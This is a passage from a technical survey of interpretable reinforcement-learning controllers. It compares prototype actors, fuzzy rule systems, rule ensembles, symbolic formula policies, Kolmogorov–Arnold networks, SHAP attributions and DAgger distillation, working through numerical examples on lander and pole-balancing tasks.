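Dividing by the total causes trouble far from every prototype. At distances of 1.59 and 1.98 the similarities are only 0.08 and 0.02, but the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, so the actor outputs the same 0.3 in a state that resembles neither example. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, solved this with a default action of zero whose similarity is always 1:

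a = Σ wₖaₖ / (1 + Σ wₖ), with wₖ = cₖφₖ.

Here aₖ is the action stored with prototype k, and cₖ is its learned importance. If both importances are 1, the nearby state now gives 0.15 and the distant one 0.027. The prototypes' share of the total weight is 50% for the nearby state and 9% for the distant one, so a reader can see that the distant state is unfamiliar. Defaulting to zero isn't always harmless, though, because on the lander a command of 0.027 runs the main engine at 51% power.

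### Choosing prototypes from visited states

Akrour and colleagues restrict prototypes to states the agent has visited. Otherwise, training could move a prototype to a pose the robot can't reach or, with camera input, to an image that shows nothing recognisable.

This restriction rules out ordinary gradient training, because the visited states are separate points. A gradient step might move a prototype to a state with 0.003 more tilt and everything else unchanged, and the agent may never have been in that state. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to pick ten prototypes from 10,000 states.

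The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of update. In each round, the current policy collects experience and, as in DTPO, a neural network helps to evaluate the actions. In one round, the prototypes stay fixed while gradient steps adjust the stored actions, their importances and the exploration noise. In the next, a random search replaces some prototypes with recently visited states, and gradient steps then adjust the stored actions and the noise.

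The search favors dropping prototypes that seldom get much weight and adding states far from the existing prototypes. To score a candidate set, it takes each visited state's similarity to its nearest prototype, subtracts the average similarity to its three nearest, and averages the results over all visited states. For one state, similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 give 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. If a second prototype sits next to the first, the similarities become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, and the result drops to 0.25. The algorithm rejects any swap that changes the policy's action probabilities by more than a set limit. It also tries deleting each prototype, and keeps the deletion if the policy stays within that limit.

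This score doesn't use reward directly. Akrour and colleagues tried choosing prototypes by how much they improved the policy, but got better results by spreading them out. The prototypes therefore show the range of states the robot visits, not necessarily the states where the choice of action mattered most.

The method is on-policy and, like PPO, doesn't train the actor with a critic's gradient. Akrour and colleagues did not try a DDPG version, but one looks feasible. The replay buffer could supply candidate states, and the critic's gradient could train the stored actions.

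### What the visited-state actor scored

The experiments compared the prototype actor with PPO and TRPO on seven continuous tasks, with 25 runs of each. TRPO is an older on-policy method that also limits how far each update can change the policy. Both comparison methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With the largest prototype sets (20 prototypes on three small tasks and 40 on four locomotion tasks), the prototype actor outperformed PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest sets, of 5 and 10 prototypes, it did worse than both on every task. The method matched neural policies, as the paper's abstract claims, only with sets four times as large as those reported as easiest to inspect.

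The best result was on the four-legged Ant, which has 28 state values and eight joints. An actor with ten prototypes consistently learned to walk, and one with 40 scored far above both networks. The ten-prototype actor has 378 parameters (280 for the prototypes, 80 for their actions, ten for their importances and eight for exploration noise), compared with 6,544 for the neural policy. On the two-legged Walker2D, even an actor with 40 prototypes learned only to keep the robot upright. The number of state values can't explain this failure, because Ant has more.

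The Metric-40 baseline in the SMOSE comparison is the 40-prototype version of "Metric", the method by Akrour and colleagues. Each of its experts outputs a constant action rather than using a linear formula. Its locomotion tests ran in PyBullet, a simulator whose robots are heavier than MuJoCo's and generally harder to control. If Vincze and colleagues took their Metric-40 scores from the plots of those tests, their comparison mixes two simulators and probably favors SMOSE.

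To find out what a prototype does, Akrour and colleagues placed the simulated robot in the prototype state and animated the result of applying the stored action for five time steps. In the one-legged Hopper, one prototype pushes off, another turns the ankle to level the foot with the floor, and a third handles the landing, in a repeating cycle. The animation is easier to understand than a list of raw state values, but it doesn't show exactly what the controller does, because the default action limits a prototype with an importance of 1 to at most half the weight, even in its own state.

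Hopper's movement relied on only three of the ten prototypes and HalfCheetah's on four. Yet when Akrour and colleagues started training with so few, the robots at best learned not to fall over. The extra prototypes seem to help training find a gait, but a person has to prune them afterwards.

The researchers also used PPO and TRPO to adjust the prototypes by gradient. Neither method produced a successful gait until the researchers added a constraint that prolonged exploration. With the constraint, at least one of the two earned a higher return than the visited-state method on each of the four robots. But the prototypes no longer had to be real states, and they explained very little. Several HalfCheetah prototypes had colliding limbs or unnatural orientations, and the researchers could no longer relate the stored actions to the way the robot moved.

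### ProtoSAC

ProtoSAC trains prototypes inside SAC rather than copying a finished network, which brings them closer to DDPG. In *This State Looks Like That* (2026), each learned prototype represents a cluster of similar states and holds a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action. The actor mixes these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC matched ordinary SAC on eight continuous-control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module.

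The value of that result for readability depends on the number of prototypes. Matching SAC with five would be far more useful to a reader than matching it with a hundred, since Akrour's actor also came close to neural policies once it had enough prototypes.

How an actor mixes its prototypes' distributions also affects which actions it tries. With the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and actions of 0.5 and −0.5, each prototype can be given a standard deviation of 0.1. The actor could average the two centres and draw actions from a single bell curve around 0.3, or it could draw from the first prototype's curve 80% of the time and from the second's 20% of the time. The average action is 0.3 either way, but the second method mostly produces actions near 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely any near 0.3. Its overall standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41. If an engineer then switches the randomness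 off and deploys the average, as is usual with SAC, the controller outputs an action that the agent rarely tried in training. This is the reverse of the soft-to-hard gap, because the agent trains on separate options and the deployed controller blends them.

*This State Looks Like That* describes ProtoSAC's explanations as faithful, and the actor does use the similarities to calculate its action. However, two states that the actor treats as similar may not look similar to a person.

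### Wrapping a trained network

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) presents the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which keeps most of a working neural agent and replaces its last step with a comparison to prototypes.

The last layer of a typical neural policy is linear, so its output is W·f(s) + b, where f, the encoder, is everything before that layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (2023), set out what PW-Net does instead. The encoder turns the state into a list of features. For each prototype, a separate linear layer projects these features into a new space, and the network measures the distance d to the prototype there. The similarity is

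log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. Each component of the action is a weighted sum of its prototypes' similarities. People choose the prototypes and set these final weights by hand, and training adjusts only the projections so that the output copies the original agent's. If steering has a right-turn prototype with weight 1 and a left-turn prototype with weight −1, similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 give a steering command of 0.5 to the right.

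A wrapper keeps nearly all of the original network. In the lander network from the first section, it would replace only the last layer, which holds less than 0.5% of the weights and offsets. Everything the agent has learned about which features of a situation matter stays in the encoder. A reader can check how the similarities add up to a steering command, but not why the network computes a high similarity between two bends.

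Kenny and colleagues describe PW-Net as "interpretable-by-design", but Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call its interpretability post-hoc. PW-Net sets the action itself, so it can't misrepresent the controller as a surrogate can. But only its last step is readable, so it falls short of an interpretable actor.

### Selecting the prototypes automatically

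Choosing prototypes by hand is practical when the state is a picture of a road, but much harder in Humanoid Standup, where the state is a long list of numbers and the action has 17 components. Vamshi and Yang automate the choice in two stages.

The first stage runs the trained agent and records its encoded states and actions. Each state is labelled by which component of its action is largest. A small network learns to map the encoded states into 50 dimensions. One part of its training objective pulls states with the same label towards a movable point and pushes other states away from it. Another part preserves the local shape of the data. After training, the recorded state nearest to each point becomes the prototype for that point's label. The second stage trains an ordinary PW-Net with these prototypes fixed.

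| Method | BipedalWalker (TD3 agent) | Car Racing (PPO agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 312.3 | 219.6 |
| PW-Net | 308.3 | 220.7 |
| PW-Net with automatic prototypes | 312.1 | 220.9 |
| Prototypes learned together with the wrapper | 197.9 | −10.2 |
| Centres of clusters within each label | −105.7 | −1.6 |

The first three rows are almost equal, which is not very surprising given that the encoder has already done most of the processing. The last two rows show that a wrapper can still make a good agent perform badly. Clustering can still work, however. Borzillo and colleagues used cluster centres only as starting points, trained them further and regularly replaced them with the nearest real examples. Their version scored 219.4 on Car Racing, against 218.4 for the original network.

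When labeling actions, Vamshi and Yang ignore the sign of each component, except that they treat left and right steering in Car Racing as separate actions. On BipedalWalker, a torque of 0.9 at one hip gets the same label as a torque of −0.9, so the one prototype chosen for that label can show a reader only one of the two. The published formula also has a problem with sign. Similarities are never negative, so a single prototype with a fixed weight could push a joint in only one direction. A walking robot needs to push its joints in both directions, so the working version presumably contains something the formula leaves out.

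Vamshi and Yang asked people how well the Car Racing prototypes represented each action. People rated the automatic and hand-picked prototypes about equally for acceleration, but slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

### When "this state looks like that one" misleads

Distances between raw states depend on units. For example, a lander may be in the air with a vertical velocity of −0.4. If a leg touches the ground and nothing else changes, the new state is at a distance of 1, because leg contact switches from 0 to 1. If the lander instead rises at 0.4, the distance is only 0.8. A prototype actor using these raw values would treat the falling lander as more similar to a rising one than to one falling just as fast with a leg down. Rescaling the inputs can change which states are most similar, so the scaling is part of the controller, and a reader needs to know it to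 understand the actor's choices. Akrour and colleagues used plain straight-line distance and acknowledge that it may suit complex states badly.

Measuring similarity in a learned space removes the dependence on units, but it also makes similarity impossible to check by inspection. In PW-Net, every prototype has its own projection, so "similar" can mean something different for each one. Two road images might be close because both show a left bend, or because both show a patch of grass that happened to appear with left bends in training.

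An explanation that names only the nearest prototype can get the direction of the action wrong. Suppose the nearest prototype has a weight of 0.4 and an action of 1, while three others each have a weight of 0.2 and an action of −1. The output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the opposite sign to the nearest prototype's action. An accurate explanation would have to list all four. Adding prototypes makes such lists longer and doesn't always improve the controller. In Vamshi and Yang's tests, the reward on BipedalWalker rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off, while on the video game Pong it rose and then fell.

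Similar states sometimes need very different actions, for example just before and just after a foot lands. With two equally important prototypes and no default action, the weight of the first is

p = σ(τ(‖s − s₂‖² − ‖s − s₁‖²)).

Multiplying this out cancels the squared terms in s and leaves a weighted sum of the state values inside the sigmoid. Two prototypes therefore behave exactly like one test in a soft decision tree, and the test becomes less steep as the prototypes get closer together.

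If the prototypes are 0.1 apart, their actions are 1 and −1, and τ = 1, the output changes only from 0.005 to −0.005 between the two prototypes. For each prototype to have a weight of 0.8 in its own state, τ would have to be about 139. But then similarity falls to about 0.000004 at a distance of 0.3, so the actor would need many more prototypes to cover the rest of the state space. Training could also compensate by storing very large actions that nearly cancel, but a person couldn't read those as advice about what to do. A learned encoder can avoid the problem by placing the two states far apart, but then a person looking at two nearly identical situations has to trust the encoding that separates them.

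## Fuzzy rules and equations as actors

A fuzzy controller blends the outputs of several rules, much as a prototype actor blends the actions of its stored examples. But a designer can put each rule's condition into words, such as "if the pole leans right". An equation actor replaces the whole policy with one formula per action. Of the 54 works in Saulières's survey that learn a readable policy directly, 12 use rules, four use an equation and three use a program.

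### A fuzzy controller by hand

In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the pole leans right" can be partly true, rather than simply true or false. A *membership function* turns an input into a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the statement holds. Its graph is usually a triangle, a ramp or a bell curve.

Suppose a controller balances a pole on a cart with two rules:

- If the pole leans right, force = 20 × (angle) + 0.6.
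- If the pole is upright, force = −2 × (cart velocity).

The membership of "leans right" rises in a straight line from 0 at an angle of 0 to 1 at 0.1 radians, while "upright" falls from 1 to 0. At an angle of 0.07, the two rules have strengths of 0.7 and 0.3. If the cart is moving right at 0.5, they propose forces of 2 and −1. The controller outputs the average, weighted by strength:

a = (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1)) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 1.1.

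In a Takagi–Sugeno controller, each fuzzy rule outputs a constant or a linear function of the inputs. When a rule has several conditions, its strength is usually the product of their membership values, so values of 0.7 and 0.5 give a strength of 0.35.

If all the outputs are constants and all the membership functions are bell curves of equal width, a rule's strength depends only on the distance between the state and the rule's centre. The controller is then the basic prototype actor of the previous section. A fuzzy controller can also give each input its own width, so a rule can cover a narrow range of tilts and a wide range of heights.

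### Training the rules through a critic

DDPG can train every number in these rules because the force changes continuously with each of them. If the critic's slope is 1.4, the constant 0.6 in the first rule gets a gradient of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. The angle at which "leans right" becomes fully true also gets a gradient, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.099 raises the force by about 0.021. Training can therefore move this boundary in small steps, which it can't do with the threshold of a hard tree.

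The deployed fuzzy controller still blends its rules, so it has no hardening step and no soft-to-hard gap. An engineer could also deploy a soft tree without hardening it, but each test in the tree usually combines all the inputs, while a fuzzy condition uses only one.

A reader still has to consider every active rule. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, measure how far one rule dominates by squaring each rule's share of the total strength and adding the squares. The result is 1 when a single rule acts and 0.58 for shares of 0.7 and 0.3. They fitted 16 rules to a PPO-trained lander network, as a surrogate rather than an actor, and the measure averaged 0.814 with triangular membership functions and 0.723 with bell curves. Bell curves never reach zero, so every rule always contributes. Triangular functions do reach zero,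 which shortens explanations, but in a state outside every rule's range the weighted average becomes zero divided by zero. The designer then needs a default action, like the one in Akrour's prototype actor.

*Modified Triplet-Average Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for interpretable neuro-fuzzy deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a Takagi–Sugeno actor in two phases and applies it to an inverted pendulum. The first phase explores the task and sets up the rules and the parameters of their conditions. Setting up the rules first makes sense because gradient steps can move and reshape existing rules but can't add a missing one. The second phase adjusts the controller with a modified version of triplet-average DDPG. Wu, Dong and colleagues designed the original method in *Reducing estimation bias via triplet-average deep deterministic policy gradient* (2020) to reduce errors in the critic's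 estimates. TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which tends to make its values too low, while the triplet method combines three. The fuzzy version reportedly trains faster, controls better and is easier to interpret.

*Hierarchical Rule-Base Reduction Based ANFIS With Online Optimization Through DDPG* uses DDPG to train a fuzzy controller that steers a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, from waypoint to waypoint. ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) is a standard way to arrange fuzzy rules so that they can be trained with gradients. The design assumes that left and right are symmetrical, which leaves fewer parameters to train. The robot's average distance from the path fell from 0.88 to 0.087 metres, typically within six to ten episodes. Zhang, Yue and colleagues also combined Takagi–Sugeno rules with DDPG to defend connected microgrids against false data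 about demand.

Gradient training has also failed. In *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) replaced the network in DQN with a fuzzy controller, which failed to learn a satisfactory policy on any of three tasks, even with three times as many rules. But DQN has no actor, so the rules had to estimate the value of every action, and the result is evidence against a fuzzy critic more than against a fuzzy actor. It resembles what Silva and colleagues found when a tree represented action values. In *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025) trained a fuzzy actor on CartPole with PPO. The actor consistently reached the maximum score of 500 after 20,000 updates, and learned faster and more stably than fuzzy controllers trained with DQN.

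When Gevaert and colleagues instead trained the fuzzy controllers to copy a DQN network, two rules were enough for CartPole and for Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. On a lander task with discrete actions, controllers with four rules matched the network in about half the runs, and those with six did so more consistently.

### Too many rules, or sets that lose their meaning

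The traditional way to build a fuzzy controller is to divide each input into sets, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and write one rule for every combination. With p sets per input and n inputs, this takes pⁿ rules. A pendulum with four state values needs 16 rules with two sets per value and 81 with three. The lander has eight state values, so it needs 256 rules with two sets per value and 6,561 with three.

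*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes a hand-designed fuzzy controller for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The controller uses five fuzzy sets for the error and five for its rate of change, which gives 25 rules for each of three channels: horizontal offset, vertical offset and heading. A single table covering all six inputs would need 5⁶ = 15,625 rules. Giving each channel its own table cuts the total to 75, but then no rule can make the steering depend on the vertical error.

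Placing rules only where the agent goes also limits their number. Huang, Angelov and Yin cluster the states the agent meets and learn a rule for each typical case. The number of rules then depends on the number of clusters, not inputs, but each rule can still have a condition for every input. In the surrogate of Araballi and colleagues, each lander rule has 34 numbers: eight centres, eight widths and 18 for the two engine formulas. Their example, "IF lander drifting left at high altitude THEN apply upward thrust with rightward correction", is much easier to read, but it lacks the numbers needed to compute the thrust.

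Training can also make the words misleading, because the critic's gradient doesn't keep "moderate" below "fast". The two sets could drift until their centres are at falling speeds of 0.30 and 0.31, each with a width of 0.1. At a speed of 0.30, both rules would then have almost half the weight. If their outputs are 8 and −7, the command is about 0.5, far from either rule's output.

Gevaert and colleagues found that their training tended to create such near-duplicates. They added a penalty that gives sets with similar centres similar widths, then merged any two sets whose overlap was more than 95% of their combined area. They also gave each condition an importance weight and deleted those weighted below 0.01. In one CartPole controller, this removed the cart's velocity entirely and left nearly all the importance on the speed of the pole's tip. But the method handled yes-or-no inputs badly,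 and the lander controllers worked best without the two leg-contact values.

### Rule ensembles with a neural critic

In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues pair a neural critic with an actor made of yes-or-no rules. They build on A2C, an on-policy method whose critic estimates the value of each state. The actor has a separate list of rules for each action. Each rule has one or more threshold conditions and a weight, and an action's score is the sum of the weights of its rules that hold. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "push left" scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and "push right" scores −0.5, the actor pushes left with a probability of 0.73.

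Gradients can adjust the weights, but not the yes-or-no conditions. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, describes how the algorithm finds new conditions. It looks for a rule that would improve the policy in a way that the existing rules can't, recalculates all the weights together, and drops the rules with the lowest weights. The site also lists mean returns over ten runs, where higher is better:

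| Task | A2C network | PPO network | SYMPOL (decision tree) | Rule ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −157.5 | −150.4 | −200 | −132.3 |
| Acrobot | −98.9 | −82.6 | −80.0 | −87.7 |
| CartPole | 453.5 | 498.7 | 500 | 499.1 |
| Blackjack | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Postman | 24.2 | 34.4 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Heating, one zone (millions) | −1.33 | −1.87 | −1.48 | −1.25 |
| Heating, five zones (millions) | −1.98 | −1.68 | −1.59 | −1.46 |

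The comparison with the A2C network is the most informative because that network uses the same basic algorithm with a neural actor. The rules score higher on all seven tasks. Yang and colleagues' claim to match or exceed representative methods is too generous for Postman, where PPO scores much higher.

The best CartPole result used 24 rules, 12 per action. Vos and Verwer's tree needs only four leaves for a nearly perfect score on the same task. The rules are also harder to use than they look, because several can hold at once and a reader has to add up the weights for both actions to know which is more likely. All seven tasks have discrete actions. For a continuous action such as thrust, the weights could add up to the action's value and DDPG could train them, but a separate search would still have to find the rules' conditions.

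### Proposing formulas and keeping the best

A formula actor dispenses with conditions. For CartPole with a continuous force, one published law is

force = 17.17 × (pole angle) + 1.2 × (angular velocity),

which earns the maximum return of 1,000. It has the form of a PID controller without the accumulated-error term. Finding such a law means choosing the inputs, the operations and the constants, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

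*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to propose formulas. The network writes one symbol at a time. For example, the sequence "+, ×, c₁, angle, ×, c₂, angular velocity" stands for c₁ × angle + c₂ × angular velocity. The algorithm then runs episodes with each proposed formula as the controller and uses the average return as the network's reward. Training makes the symbols in the best-scoring formulas more likely and ignores the other formulas, because the goal is to find a single best formula. A separate search tunes the constants.

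Like the gradient-free search described earlier, this method doesn't require a critic, but it needs two million episodes on each of the simplest tasks. When a task has several actions, the method also needs a trained neural policy as an anchor, so that it doesn't have to find all the formulas at once.

Policies can also be short programs. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) learn such programs without copying a trained network. They blend alternative program structures during training so that policy gradients can adjust the structure and the constants together. A program with only if-then-else choices and linear formulas is a decision tree with linear leaves. A later section uses programs to measure how readable a policy is.

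### Pruning a network until a formula is left

*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ESPL, which learns formulas by gradient-based training. ESPL starts with a network whose units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients. Every layer also receives the original state, so a formula can use a raw input at any depth. The initial network is itself a very large formula, and training has to remove most of it.

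Each connection has a weight and a probability of being kept. In every update, the algorithm randomly switches connections on or off with these probabilities and uses a straight-through estimator to get their gradients. The loss includes the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of connections left. The target for this number falls gradually, so the network can first learn to control the task and then lose the connections that matter least. SAC trains the network with an ordinary neural critic. After training, the critic and a small network for exploration noise are discarded.

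The more common penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. It would penalize the weight of 17.17 in the CartPole equation about 14 times as much as the weight of 1.2, even though each adds just one term to read. When Guo and colleagues used that penalty, the return fell from 2,442 to 1,546 on Hopper and from 309 to 7 on BipedalWalker.

They compared ESPL with tuned neural policies from a public collection. "Regression" in the table means fitting formulas to the actions of the best neural policy:

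| Task | DDPG | SAC | Regression | Landajuela's search | ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −155.6 | −154.8 | −1,206.9 | −155.4 | −151.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 266.1 | 276.9 | 56.1 | 261.4 | 283.6 |
| Hopper | 1,679 | 2,613 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 |
| BipedalWalker | 209 | 308 | −111 | 312 | 309 |

The formulas compare well with the networks, but each ESPL score is the best of three runs, so the table doesn't show how reliable training is. The Hopper formulas use a fourteenth state value, while the standard MuJoCo Hopper has only 11, so these scores aren't comparable with the MuJoCo results in earlier sections.

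ESPL used 500 episodes on the simplest tasks, 1,000 on the lander and 3,000 on Hopper. Landajuela's search used 4,000 times as many on the simplest tasks and about 130 times as many on Hopper. However, ESPL's formulas are longer, averaging 12.9 operators, constants and variables per action, compared with 8.3 for the search. Guo and colleagues call their formulas "only slightly longer", which is hard to reconcile with the lander, where the averages are 16.5 and 6.5.

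Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to generate a new formula for each variant of a task. For CartPole, the formula is a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular velocity, with larger weights when the pole is longer or the motor is weaker.

### The lander's control law in full

ESPL's lander controller, with its average return of 283.6 over 1,000 episodes, consists of two formulas:

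main = (0.14 − 2.57v) × (0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5h)) − 1.44

side = 4.42 sin(2.54φ + 0.03) − 5.72u − 0.4 + [6.5ω + 2.13 cos(0.78 sin(4.15x − 0.05) + 1.98) + 0.98] / (4.71c + 0.77)

Here h is the height, v the vertical velocity, u the horizontal velocity, φ the tilt, ω its rate of change and x the horizontal position. The value c is 1 when one particular leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise.

The main-engine formula gives a descent schedule in which the lander may fall quickly while it is high but must slow down as it approaches the pad. The engine starts when the command rises above 0, which happens at a falling speed of 0.53 at a height of 1, 0.34 at a height of 0.5 and 0.17 at a height of 0.1. Like the simple braking rule in the first section, the formula ignores tilt, but the high return suggests that the side boosters usually keep the lander upright.

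### Kolmogorov–Arnold network actors

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns curves instead of weights. In a single layer, each output is a sum of curves, one per input:

a = ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂) + … + ψₙ(xₙ).

An engineer can plot each curve to see how that input changes the action. Adding the curves' values is as easy as adding the terms of a linear formula, but the curves can be nonlinear.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses a one-layer KAN as the actor and an ordinary neural network as the critic, trains them with PPO, and then extracts formulas from the KAN's learned curves. The curves are differentiable, so DDPG could train the same actor. If an extracted formula replaces the curves in the controller, small fitting errors change its behaviour, so an engineer should test its return again.

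A single layer sums one curve per input, so it can't represent some useful controllers, in which the effect of one input depends on another. In the lander's law, for example, one extra unit of falling speed raises the main command by 2.4 at a height of 1 and by 6.5 at a height of 0.1. A second layer can represent this dependence, but it feeds sums of curves into further curves, so a reader can no longer attribute the action to one input at a time.

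Much of the interest in KANs concerns their size more than their readability. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses PPO, reports that KANs with far fewer parameters perform comparably to ordinary networks. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites later KAN controllers for robot trajectories and four-legged walking, and a 2025 thesis at KTH Royal Institute of Technology on extracting formulas from KANs in reinforcement learning. A walking controller with several KAN layers may be smaller than an ordinary neural network but just as hard to understand.

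### When a short formula is hard to understand

The lander's side formula fits on one line, but its response to horizontal position is easy to misread. Guo and colleagues explain that the side boosters move the spacecraft towards the centre of the pad. While the leg is off the ground, the position term contributes about −1.0 to the command above the centre and −2.6 at x = 0.39. Further right, the inner sine reverses this trend, and at x = 0.78 the lander gets the same −1.0 correction as it would above the centre. A reader who trusted the explanation would expect the correction to keep growing. The controller probably scores well because the lander seldom drifts that far.

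Printed formulas can also leave out part of the controller. ESPL replaces the logarithm of any number below a small limit with the logarithm of that limit, and it replaces a quotient with 0 when the denominator is too small or negative. These substitutions keep training stable, but they also apply when the controller runs. At touchdown, the lander's height h approaches zero, where log(0.5h) is undefined, so a program that used only the printed formula could produce an error.

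Guo and colleagues acknowledge that formulas become harder to interpret as tasks get harder. One of their Hopper formulas contains two nearly identical exponentials. Treating both as a single quantity z, and writing s₁ for the first state value, the torque is

0.83 + [1.12s₁ − 0.47 − 0.1z(5.59s₁ − 0.08)] / (0.23 + 0.21z).

When z is close to 0, the formula is roughly 4.9s₁ − 1.2. When z is very large, it is roughly −2.7s₁ + 0.9, so the torque responds to s₁ in the opposite direction. In between, it is a weighted average of the two lines, with weights of 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.21z) and 0.21z / (0.23 + 0.21z). The formula is therefore a fuzzy controller with two rules, although its original form obscures both the rules and the gate that weights them. The gate depends on four state values, including s₁, through a product inside the exponential. Rewriting the formula as two lines and a gate makes it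 longer but much easier to read.

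## Explaining a trained network compared with building in a readable actor

An engineer who wants a controller that people can follow can train a readable actor through a critic or start by training an ordinary network. The network can stay in control of the lander while a tool such as SHAP scores how much each state value contributed to a particular command, or while a surrogate describes the network's general behaviour. The engineer can also distill the network into a tree and let the tree control the lander.

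Fidelity to the network matters only while the network is in control (see the first section). Once a distilled tree has replaced it, the tree's return and readability matter instead.

### Scoring the inputs behind one action

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. For a controller, the members are the state variables and the earnings are the action. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) gives a version for deterministic policies, the kind DDPG trains. This version measures how the average action changes as the state variables become known one at a time, and averages each variable's effect over every possible order.

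Suppose the main-engine command averages 0.1 over all the states the lander visits, 0.5 over those with the present falling speed, and 0.2 over those with the present tilt. In the present state, the command is 0.8. If only these two inputs are counted, falling speed adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes after tilt, so its score is the average, 0.5. Tilt adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its score is 0.2. The two scores add up to 0.7, the amount by which the command exceeds its average over all states.

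A reader can't predict from these scores what the controller would do at another speed. A score of 0.5 could come from a controller that brakes harder the faster the lander falls, or from one that gives the same burst of thrust at any speed above a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that attributions can build trust by matching what people expect, but that they don't let anyone reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour.

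Correlated inputs can also make the scores misleading. Suppose a controller uses only vertical velocity, and the lander always passes a given height at the same velocity. Height then predicts the command as well as velocity does, so the two inputs get equal scores. An engineer would conclude that the controller responds to height, although changing the height reading alone would not change the command. Treating the inputs as independent avoids this error, but it requires evaluating the network at combinations of height and velocity that never occur.

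Li and colleagues use the scores to build a readable policy. Their method groups the visited states by their scores, with one group per available action, and fits a linear formula to the states on the border between two groups. From a DQN network for CartPole it extracted

−0.5 × (cart position) − 0.687 × (cart velocity) − 1.09 × (pole angle) − (angular velocity) − 0.018,

whose sign determines whether to push left or right. The extracted policies performed competitively with the networks on CartPole and Mountain Car. But the method needs a separate group for every action, so it can't handle a continuous throttle.

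### How closely a surrogate matches the network

A surrogate covers many states, so its fidelity has to be measured across many states. Araballi and colleagues fitted 16 fuzzy rules to a PPO-trained lander network, and the rules matched 81.5% of the network's actions, compared with 60.1% for a decision tree with 16 leaves. The difference looks much smaller as a mean squared error, which was 0.0053 for the rules and 0.0074 for the tree, or typical errors of about 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

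A matching rate counts a near miss as a failure, while a mean squared error can hide rare but serious mistakes. A mean squared error of 0.0053 could mean that the surrogate is off by about 0.07 in every state, or that it is exactly right in 99% of states and off by 0.73 in the rest. On the lander, a difference of 0.73 can determine whether it brakes or coasts.

Araballi and colleagues also ran the network and each surrogate from the same starting states. They compared the resulting descents using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that follow a similar course at different speeds. The average distance from the network's descent was 1.05 for the rules and 1.32 for the tree.

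### Why copying logged actions fails

The simplest way to distill a network is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes in them, then fit a decision tree to that data. The tree can match the recorded actions closely and still fail when it controls the system.

Suppose a pole's tilt x becomes 1.2x + a one step after a push of a. The network always pushes with a = −x, which reduces the tilt to a fifth of its size. Nearly all the recorded tilts are therefore tiny, and a small tree fitted to them might use a single leaf for all positive tilts, with their average push of −0.003. If the pole then tilts by 0.02, the tree's push differs from the network's by only 0.017. The network would bring the tilt down to 0.004, but under the tree it grows to 0.021, then to 0.0222, and after 20 steps it has passed 0.2, where the pole counts as fallen.

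*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses the usual name for this problem, covariate shift: the student's own errors take it to states that are missing from its training data. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects data from those states. With a tree as the student and a network as the teacher, it works as follows:

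1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of these states, without carrying out its answers.
4. Add the new pairs of states and teacher's actions to all the earlier ones, and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that performed best in test episodes.

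In the example, the first tree's runs would reach tilts of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the teacher would label them with pushes of −0.05, −0.1 and −0.2. The next tree could then give larger tilts their own leaves. The general version of DAgger lets the teacher take over some steps during data collection, with a probability β that falls over time. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that DAgger trains each new policy on all the trajectories so far, whereas most reinforcement learning tries to fit only fresh data.

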